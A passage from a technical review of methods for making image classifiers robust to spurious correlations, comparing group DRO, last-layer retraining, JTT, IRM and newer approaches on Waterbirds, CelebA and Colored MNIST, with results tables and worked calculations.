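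Some information may also be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fit the new classifier to features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, also keep ERM's features frozen, but use the validation examples with the highest loss to guide the new last layer, so they need no group labels.

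### Comparing the methods

The table lists the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. For group DRO, the first column of figures shows the result with the strong penalty and the adjustment for group size.

| Method | Group labels in fitting | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 60.0% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Reweighting | training set | – | 87.6% | – |
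| Subsampling | training set | – | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | training set | 90.5% | 87.1% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set | – | – | 92.9% |

The three ERM results differ by more than 25 points, while the methods that use groups all fall between 87% and 93%. A method's gain over ERM therefore depends heavily on which ERM result is the baseline. Last-layer retraining has the highest figure, but Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with published results for the other methods, including 91.4% for group DRO, rather than tuning them all in the same way. Its practical advantages are clearer, since it needs group labels only for a small validation set and requires training the network only once.

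### Mislabelled birds

Wrong labels in the data could distort these comparisons. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) gives an error rate of about 4% for the species labels in CUB, the source of the birds. Most of these errors may not matter for Waterbirds, because a species error makes the Waterbirds label wrong only if it confuses a waterbird with a landbird. *GIST* (2023) shows two errors that leave the label correct: a yellow-rumped warbler labelled as a blue-headed vireo, and a white-throated sparrow labelled as a grasshopper sparrow. All four species are landbirds.

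Even a few such errors would have a large effect in the small groups. If 1% of the landbirds were labelled "waterbird", about 37 training photographs would be wrong. They would make up 3.3% of everything labelled as a waterbird, because landbirds are so much more common. About two of the 56 photographs labelled as waterbirds on land would then show landbirds. With reweighting, each of these mislabelled photographs would count as much as 62 photographs of landbirds on land. Group DRO would raise the weight of the whole group because of their high losses. If the test set had the same errors, a perfect classifier would score about 97% on the photographs labelled as waterbirds.

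Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that methods that use high loss to find hard examples also select mislabelled ones, which tend to have high losses too. They deliberately flipped labels and found that even a method designed for noisy labels became much less accurate when the errors were concentrated in the minority groups.

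Wrong labels cannot explain why ERM does badly on Waterbirds, though. The network trained on the usual mix got 73.8% in the worst group when the birds had land or water behind them, and 93.7% when the same kinds of bird, labelled the same way, were on a grey background. Label errors would lower both figures. They could still affect the ranking of the correction methods, whose scores are only a few points apart.

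### Two validation examples per group

Tuning is easy on Waterbirds because its validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. If it had the same mix as the training set, it would have about 14, and the standard error of 85% accuracy in that group would be nearly 10 percentage points instead of 3. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set so that they could compare the methods with stable settings, and warned that tuning would be noisier on a skewed one.

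Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a much harder situation on five datasets, none of them Waterbirds. Four of the datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. Each of these four had two versions, one with a minority group in both classes and one with a minority group in only one class. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural mix, and its smallest group had 93 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

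| Task (cue) | Classes with a minority group | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | both | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| | one | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | both | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| | one | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond hair (gender) | both | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| | one | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
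| Cancer in tissue (colour tint of the hospital) | both | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| | one | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| Maturity of follicles (size) | both | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Each method helped a great deal on some datasets, but on others it hardly helped or slightly lowered accuracy. Delzer and Bender blame much of this instability on model selection. If a group has only two validation images, its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one version of a network is right on 70% of a group and another on 50%, and their errors are independent, the better version scores higher on two images only 47% of the time. They tie 36% of the time, and the worse version scores higher 17% of the time.

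Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels that came from clustering heat maps of the networks' decisions. Although these labels contained errors, group DRO's mean accuracy over the four groups rose from 61.3% to 64.2% with them on one version of the brightness task, apparently by chance.

The study also used both methods in ways that probably weakened them. It retrained the last layer on 32 images (372 for follicles) that the network had already seen in training, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out images work significantly better. Delzer and Bender acknowledge this. They also applied group DRO to networks that already relied on the cue, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training on Waterbirds. None of the networks was pretrained on ImageNet. On the follicles, where the groups were larger, both methods raised worst-group accuracy by about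 20 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a problem with very small groups than evidence against the gains on Waterbirds.

The most consistent method in the study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not use group labels. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, uses a teacher to identify those whose true class has not changed, and adds them to the training data. In these tests the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so the method used information that the other methods did not have.

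### A cue that belongs to no group

Given enough examples, these methods protect against changes in the proportions of the known groups. Group DRO's objective covers every test distribution of the form $Q = \sum_g q_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$.

Suppose the test photographs have a watermark that no training photograph had. Every $P_g$ gives watermarked photographs a probability of zero, so every mixture $Q$ does too, whatever its weights. The objective therefore does not cover the watermarked test set.

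Two classifiers can agree on all unstamped pictures even if one ignores the stamp and the other labels every stamped picture "landbird". The second is then wrong on every stamped waterbird, but both have the same loss on every training example and therefore in every group. Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling cannot favor the first classifier over the second, because they only change how much each existing example counts. Last-layer retraining cannot either, unless its balanced set includes stamped pictures.

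Defining a new group called "stamped waterbirds" would not help if it had no examples. Its average loss would be undefined, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no training data. Delzer and Bender also note that group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples from every group.

A cue that occurs in the training data but that nobody has annotated is also a problem. If 30% of the waterbirds and 0.3% of the landbirds carried a stamp, regardless of background, balancing the four groups would remove the link between background and bird but leave the stamp 100 times as common on waterbirds. The stamp would still add $\ln 100 = 4.61$ to the log-odds of "waterbird", as in the worked example, and could still make a correct answer wrong. UrbanCars, a benchmark with two cues, tests how group DRO performs when it is given labels for only one of them.

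Li and colleagues compensated for the lack of examples by adding random watermarks to ImageNet's training photographs, but they already knew which kind of watermark to add.

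## CelebA: methods that must find the groups themselves

Most photo datasets have no group labels, and their makers often do not know which cue to annotate. Some methods therefore try to infer the groups from the training data. CelebA is a convenient test for these methods because its celebrity portraits have labels for hair colour, gender and other attributes. Researchers can hide the gender labels during training and still use them to measure worst-group accuracy.

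The task is again to recognize blond hair. Gender is the spurious cue because few of the blond people in CelebA are men. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the ERM accuracies in the table.

| Group | Training photographs | Share | Accuracy with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| Other men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
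| Other women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |

The average accuracy is 95.6%. If the 19,962 test photographs have the same mix of groups as the training set, about 170 of them show blond men, so a worst-group accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

A man's face is much stronger evidence against blond hair than a woman's face is for it. A rule that answered "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right on only 55% of the training photographs, because most of the women are not blond. Measured as in the stamp example, a woman's face adds 0.60 to the log-odds of "blond" and a man's face subtracts 2.13. Blond hair is also uncommon, which subtracts another 1.74 for men and women alike. A method can therefore raise accuracy on blond men considerably just by correcting for the rarity of blond hair, without correcting for gender.

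### Guessing the groups from a model's mistakes

If a network relies on a cue, its mistakes should fall mainly where the cue misleads. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses this in three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM, but stop early so that it cannot memorize the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong into an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network on all the data, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times.

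On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men. They made up 9.4% of the set, more than ten times their share of the training data. But by the published figures, about three quarters of the set were blond women, so much of the extra weight went to blond people in general. Liu and colleagues suspect this happens because the blond label is rare. Similarly, the error set on Waterbirds contains many waterbirds on water. Leaving those out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

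Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every ten epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was only 77.1%. An older method, CVaR DRO, reselects its examples at every step and minimizes the loss over those with the highest current loss. Its best setting on CelebA used the worst 0.85% of examples, which matches the blond men's share of the data, yet it upweighted only 13% of the blond men.

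*Learning from Failure* (2020) (LfF) trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network minimizes a modified loss, $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct label. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary log-loss gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the cue. The second network gives each example the weight

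$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the log losses of the biased and the main network. Suppose the main network gives the right label a probability of 0.5 on two photographs. If the biased network gives it 0.05 on a blond man and 0.95 on a blond woman, the weights are 0.81 and 0.07.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) (EIIL) divides the training data into environments, subsets in which the cue relates to the label differently. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes it as a two-stage process. The first stage takes a reference model $f$, usually from ERM, and gives every example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. It chooses these probabilities to maximize a penalty, which in its common form is

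$$\sum_{e} \Big\| \nabla_{w} R_e(w f)\big|_{w=1} \Big\|^2 ,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The gradient measures whether scaling all of the model's scores up or down would reduce the loss there. If the model relies on gender, larger scores would help on photographs where gender suggests the right answer, and smaller ones would help where it misleads. Separating the two kinds makes the penalty large. The second stage trains a new model to do well in both environments.

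### The labels used for tuning

None of these methods requires group labels for the training set, but Liu and colleagues chose the settings using a group-labelled validation set. They then repeated the tuning using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, tuned on the worst group | Worst-group accuracy, tuned on the average |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |
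| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the labels, all three did worse than ERM, which scored 47.2% when tuned on the worst group. Group DRO, which also had group labels for the training set, reached 88.9%.

The collapse happens because anyone tuning for average accuracy will reject the settings that help blond men. Raising the accuracy on blond men from 47.2% to 81.1% adds only 0.3 points to the average, but JTT's average accuracy was 88.0%, well below ERM's 95.6%. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically leads to weaker penalties on large weights and longer training, which let a network memorize the exceptions.

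Most of JTT's lost accuracy comes from labeling non-blond people as blond. It correctly classified at least 81.1% of blond people of each gender, so mistakes on them can explain at most 2.8 of its 12 points of error. If the test mix matches the training mix, only about 56% of the people it labeled blond were blond, compared with 84% for ERM. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off on several datasets: models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (the lowest share of correct predictions for any predicted class).

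A few labels can be enough to tune JTT. It still reached 82.2% when Liu and colleagues cut the CelebA validation set to 993 photographs, which would include about eight blond men.

### A comparison under equal tuning

SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, compares 20 methods on 12 datasets. The researchers tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and reran the best combination three times. In the hardest version, neither the training nor the validation data had group labels. Methods that normally need groups used classes as the groups, and the researchers selected models by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels.

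| Method | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Mean over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| LfF | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| CVaR DRO | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Resampling the classes equally | 74.1% | 64.3% |

JTT and LfF did worse than ERM on CelebA. JTT has two extra settings to tune, so 16 trials may have been too few, but a user without group labels would face the same difficulty. Resampling the classes did best of the methods listed, although it does not try to find the groups. It removes the 1.74 that the rarity of blond hair subtracts from the log-odds and leaves gender as strong a cue as before.

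Selecting by worst-class accuracy also worked better than selecting by average accuracy. In a test of when to stop training on CelebA, worst-class accuracy fell 5.0 points short of the best possible choice, compared with 18.6 points for average accuracy. Over six datasets, the gaps were 1.8 and 15.0 points. Worst-class accuracy suits CelebA because the worst group there is in the class with lower accuracy. It would probably help less on datasets where that isn't the case.

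The gains also depended on the kind of shift. Rebalancing only the classifier on top of the features raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by rare classes. It had no effect where the problem was mainly rare attribute values, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test set had attribute values absent from training.

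### Training on 988 group labels

If somebody has to label part of the validation set anyway, a method can also train on those labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) uses them to train a classifier for the cue, here gender. The classifier gives every training photograph a probability for each gender, and group DRO then uses these probabilities in place of fixed group labels. If the classifier gives a portrait an 80% probability of showing a man, the portrait counts 0.8 towards the men's group and 0.2 towards the women's.

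They compare this method, PG-DRO, with JTT and with SSA, which also predicts group labels for the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA when only part of the validation set has group labels.

| Method | All labelled | 10% labelled | 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| SSA | 89.8% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| PG-DRO | 90.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

Five percent is 988 photographs. Group DRO, which used group labels on all 182,637 training and validation photographs, reached 88.7% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between it and PG-DRO is within the noise. EIIL, tuned on the fully labelled validation set, reached 83.3%.

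PG-DRO needs so few group labels because its classifier has to recognize men rather than blond men. A random sample of 988 portraits contains more than 400 men but only about eight blond men. Ghosal and Li attribute part of the method's benefit to expressing uncertainty about ambiguous images, but the CelebA results give little support for this because PG-DRO's lead over group DRO is smaller than the variation between runs. PG-DRO also requires someone to know that gender is the spurious cue.

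### Why the training data alone cannot identify the groups

Like Eisenstein, Lin and colleagues argue in *ZIN* (2022) that a method cannot separate core features from cues using inputs and labels alone, without further assumptions or information. Suppose every picture has a shape and a colour, and each agrees with the label 90% of the time, independently within each class. One team wants a classifier for shape and another wants one for colour. Their training data have the same distribution, so a method given only these data will form the same groups for both teams, and for one team it will treat the core feature as the cue.

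When the core feature is always right and the cue is not, the data do contain a hint. But using it requires assuming that the labels have no errors, and the hint disappears if the cue is always right too. *ZIN* therefore infers the environments from extra information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues also object that dividing the data in a separate first stage makes the result depend on the model used in that stage and offers no theoretical guarantee.

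JTT assumes that a briefly trained network gets the minority wrong, and LfF assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the core feature. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a method that treats simple features as spurious fails on coloured digits when the task is to name the colour instead of the digit. They assume instead that the cue is stronger than the core feature, and look for examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. In their mathematical model, this works only if the cue is at least 1.05 times as large as the core feature when it agrees with the label 95% of the time, and at least 1.41 times as large when it agrees 75% of the time.

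EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the cue. On coloured digits with fewer than 10% wrong labels, shape predicted the label better than colour did, and ERM did well while EIIL failed. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour was the better predictor, and EIIL did better than a method given the true environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* leaves open how to choose the reference model in general.

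With several cues, these methods may also find only the one that the first model uses, a case that UrbanCars tests.

### Changing the model or its training

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the picture. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead train a model of $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the picture given a label, and choose the label with the highest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. For images they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. At test time they add noise to a portrait and run the model once with the label "blond" and once with "not blond" to remove it. They average each label's error over several noise samples and choose the label with the smaller average.

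An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a cue fits most of the labels, but a generative model has to model the whole image, including both the hair and the face. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all the networks from scratch and selected them by class-balanced accuracy, without using group labels.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.5% | 32.2% |
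| LfF | 34.0% | 28.9% |
| JTT | 42.1% | 32.9% |
| Class-balanced training | 68.9% | 31.6% |
| Generative classifier | 69.4% | 79.4% |

On CelebA, the generative classifier beat class balancing by only half a point and had lower in-distribution accuracy (91.2% versus 94.1%). The Waterbirds result is much stronger evidence for the approach. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

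The approach assumes that the core feature varies less within a class than the cue does. In a small synthetic task with a very reliable core feature, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the cue after 16 training examples. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. The approach also still takes too much computation to be practical, because it needs many passes through a large network for each picture.

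Training with a large learning rate requires no second model. Barsbey and colleagues explain its effect by how fast the network's scores grow. Suppose a network follows the cue with a score of $k$, so that its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-k})$ when the cue is right and $\ln(1+e^{k})$ when it is wrong. If the cue is wrong for one example in a hundred, that example contributes 4% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 88% at $k = 5$. Overconfident mistakes therefore upweight the minority much as JTT does, but during a single training run. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose with the learning rate in a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. Barsbey and colleagues plot the rise on a normalized scale, so the plot doesn't show its actual size.

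### Finding latent groups in 2026

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) build the guessed groups into the network. After a first round of training, they split each class into an "easy" part that the network got right and a "hard" part that it got wrong. They then train the network to predict these four parts, which they can split again. The part predicted for a new portrait gives both its class and its likely group. To decide when to stop splitting, they use the lowest accuracy among the predicted groups in place of true worst-group accuracy.

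This method reached 86.1% on CelebA without any group labels, compared with 40.3% for ERM. The hard part of the blond class contained 73.3% of the blond men. The easy part kept only 74.2% of the blond women, so the hard part probably still contained more women than men. Garg and colleagues state that they assume the minority's features are not easy to learn. If they are, the split will not isolate the minority.

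*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) looks for groups by clustering the CLIP features of the photographs within each class. It then trains an image generator to produce pictures from any cluster. The generated pictures double the size of the training set, with more added for rare clusters, and also provide a balanced set for retraining the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 85.7%, again without group labels.

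Most of this gain came from retraining the last layer. The extra training pictures alone raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 49.8%, whereas retraining the last layer on 564 generated pictures raised it to 82.6%. Using a group-balanced set of real photographs instead gave only 62.8%, but Luo and colleagues drew that set once, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated samples. *SAGE* also uses outside information, because CLIP and the image generator were trained on large collections of captioned pictures, which probably helped them distinguish men from women.

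With about 170 blond men in the test set, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so these results do not establish which of the two methods is better. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.3% for a third method, but with more help from group labels. The method infers two environments by splitting the training data at the median of a score for how well each example fits its class. Even a perfect split would raise blond men's share only from 0.9% of the training data to 1.7% of one half. The method then retrains the last layer on group-labelled validation data and uses the same labels to choose the model. Luo and colleagues list 88.3% for last-layer retraining on such labels without inferred environments, so the environments may account for only about one point of the result.

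## Colored MNIST: a cue that reverses at test time

A cue's correlation with the label often differs from one source of data to the next, while the core feature's stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using this difference to tell the two apart, and they built Colored MNIST to test the idea. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They turned it into a two-class task:

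1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. Each label then flips with a probability of 25%.
3. Images with label 1 become red and images with label 0 become green, except that the colours swap with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in a second and 90% in the test environment.

In the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses, each training environment has 30,000 images and the test environment has 10,000.

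### Why ERM falls below chance

The colour depends on the label after the flip, so it carries information that the shape lacks.

| Classifier | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (red means 1) | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A classifier that uses both shape and colour is no more accurate in training than one that uses colour alone. As in the stamp example, the log-odds from the two features add up. Shape adds or subtracts $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$. Colour is right 85% of the time across the two training environments, so it adds or subtracts $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ and always outweighs shape. Even with unlimited data, ERM would therefore learn a rule that scores 85% in training and 10% in the test environment, where guessing scores 50%.

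Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% on new images from the training environments, so the network must have memorized some of its training images. It did not follow the colour on every test image, because doing so would have given 10% accuracy.

Giving one training environment more weight does not help, because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in any mix of the two. The test environment is a new mix of the four groups formed by label and colour, so group DRO could handle it if each image had a colour annotation. Arjovsky and colleagues' method requires only a record of which environment each image came from.

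### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a classifier into two parts: $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and $w$, which turns the features into an answer. It looks for features on which one and the same $w$ is the best possible classifier in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

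where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Colour fails this condition. About 80% of red images have label 1 in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the best log-odds for "red" are 1.39 in the first and 2.20 in the second. The best log-odds for the shape are 1.10 in both.

Solving this problem exactly means running one optimization inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

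$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the score directly, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, is the squared gradient that EIIL maximizes to infer environments, but here training keeps it small. This squared gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the scores would lower the loss.

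A colour-only classifier with scores of ±1.73 shows how the penalty works. Its scores are too confident where colour is right 80% of the time, giving a gradient of $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.80) = 0.087$, and not confident enough where colour is right 90% of the time, giving a gradient of −0.087. The penalty is the sum of the squared gradients, 0.015. A shape-only classifier has no penalty, but its losses in the two environments add up to 1.125, compared with 0.845 for the colour-only classifier. When the penalty is multiplied by $\lambda$ and added to the losses, the shape-only classifier has the lower total only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

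IRM scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. A network trained with ERM on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% limit for any classifier that ignores colour.

The 66.9% is a favourable figure. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and chose the best network based partly on its results in the test environment, but set ERM's settings arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods and a squared loss. IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But someone without test labels would have to choose the network with the best training objective, and that network did notably worse in the test environment than a predictor that always outputs zero.

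### The case against IRM

IRMv1's penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces, because it measures only whether rescaling all the scores together would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues show the consequences on a simplified Colored MNIST, in which the input is two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test time. Labels are +1 or −1, and the scores below are for an image whose shape indicates +1.

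| Predictor | Score if colour agrees with shape | Score if colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM, penalty with very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

All three predictors follow the shape and are right 90% of the time, but the one trained with the penalty depends on colour more than the ERM predictor does. Its penalty is zero no matter how often colour is right, so adding environments does not rule it out. IRM switches to the shape-only predictor only when that predictor has a lower loss, which happens when colour is right in roughly 29% to 71% of the training data on average.

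A very large $\lambda$ is also risky with finite data. When Kamath and colleagues changed the reliability of the shape by at most half a percentage point per environment, to imitate sampling error, the only predictor that satisfied the strict version of the penalty was the one that always outputs zero. They know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses how many environments IRM needs. In its model, the core features and the cues are normally distributed with means that depend on the label, and the cues' means also depend on the environment. If the input is a linear function of these features and each environment supplies unlimited data, IRM finds the best predictor that ignores the cues when the number of environments exceeds the number of cue dimensions. With that many environments or fewer, a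 predictor that uses the cues satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it.

For example, suppose two environments share two cues of equal variance. One cue has a strength of 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and the other has strengths of 1 and 2. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both environments, so it passes IRM's test. If a third environment gave both cues a strength of 2, the sum would have a strength of 4 there and would fail the test.

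When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, more environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the cues wherever training data are dense and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With many cue dimensions, it agrees with the ideal classifier on all but a tiny share of the training data, and its penalty is close to zero. But if the cues' centres in a new environment are far enough from those in training, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the cues there also strongly favour the wrong label, its error rate is close to 97.5% or higher. The construction proves that the two classifiers have nearly the same value under IRM's objective, but not that training would find the one that fails.

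Kamath and colleagues object that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the classifier memorize where the training data lie. They cite Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. Colored MNIST meets that requirement, since both colours occur with every digit in all three environments. Its two training environments would also be enough for its one cue under the linear theorem.

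Two environments can also suffice in other cases. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof requires more environments for larger models, but they suspected that fewer are often enough. Kamath and colleagues proved that, for inputs with finitely many values, almost any two environments identify every invariant predictor if the probabilities depend on the environment through a sufficiently smooth (analytic) function. That result applies to the exact invariance condition, but their proof for the penalty needs infinitely many environments. The theory therefore supports the idea behind IRM better than it supports the algorithm used in practice.

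IRM also needs the relationship between colour and label to differ between environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version of the task in which each of two labels had two colours, in proportions of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colour in common, each colour identified its label in both environments, so colour was as invariant as shape. Even with varied environments, ERM has matched IRM on wider collections of datasets.

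### When removing a cue is learnable

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) separate three obstacles to removing spurious correlations: environments that are too similar, too little data and too little computation. Their statistical results assume normally distributed data with $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are core and $d-k$ are spurious. They measure the diversity of the environments by $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between environments in a cue's average value when the core features are the same.

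If the cues relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core features. The core features can be identified if the differences between environments cover every spurious dimension. This takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same number as in the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

The amount of data needed per environment is then proportional to

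$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Well below this threshold every method has a large error in the worst case, and well above it the error can shrink as data accumulate. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments without changing $\gamma$ halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. This formula assumes that no spurious direction varies much less than $\gamma$ suggests.

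The computational obstacle can remain when the other two are gone. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single core direction that an exhaustive search could find from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse recovery problem that they assume is hard. This assumption does not follow from known results, although related problems are thought to be hard because finding a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network, is thought to be hard. The constructed problems are worst cases. Fast methods can succeed when, for example, each cue's correlation with the label changes visibly between environments. Zhou and colleagues consider this approximately true of Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds.

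Networks were also trained on a version of Colored MNIST with $\gamma = 0.4$, where $\gamma$ is the difference between the training environments' colour-swap probabilities. "Adv-Color" is trained on the coloured images with an objective that suppresses colour information.

| Method | OOD accuracy, 500 training images | OOD accuracy, 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
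| Adv-Color | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Greyscale images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

IRM's gap with the greyscale network shrank from 10 points to 2, as the theory would suggest. But ERM's gap shrank too, from 13 points to 3, and IRM's lead over ERM is only about as large as the standard deviation across the five runs.

The data also differ from those in the original task, where flipped labels limit any classifier that ignores colour to 75% accuracy. A greyscale network can reach 93% only if the labels are much less noisy, which reduces the advantage ERM gets from using colour. By the same measure, $\gamma$ is 0.1 in the original task. If the formula carried over to neural networks, the original task would need 16 times as much data as an otherwise identical task with $\gamma = 0.4$.

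In another comparison, with 2,000 training images, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 increased worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM. IRM's 7-point lead at $\gamma = 0$ cannot come from comparing the environments, because colour behaved identically in both. The penalty may have acted as ordinary regularization. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring how much the correlations vary between environments before attributing a failure to the algorithm. If the correlations vary little, they recommend collecting more varied data.

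### Relearning the colour at test time

IRM aims to discard the colour, but a colour that is wrong 90% of the time is more informative than a shape that is right 75% of the time. A classifier that read red as 0 and green as 1 would score 90% in the test environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) introduces Stable Feature Boosting, which uses the shape to work out from unlabelled test images what the colour now means:

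1. Train a shape classifier with an invariance method such as IRM, together with separate features for the colour. Calibrate the shape classifier so that its probabilities match how often it is right. Ideally it gives its preferred label a probability of 75%.
2. Use these probabilities as soft labels $\hat y$ for the test images. Only 10% of red test images have label 1, but their average soft label is 0.40 because the shape is often misleading.
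3. Correct for the errors in the soft labels:

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{colour}) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

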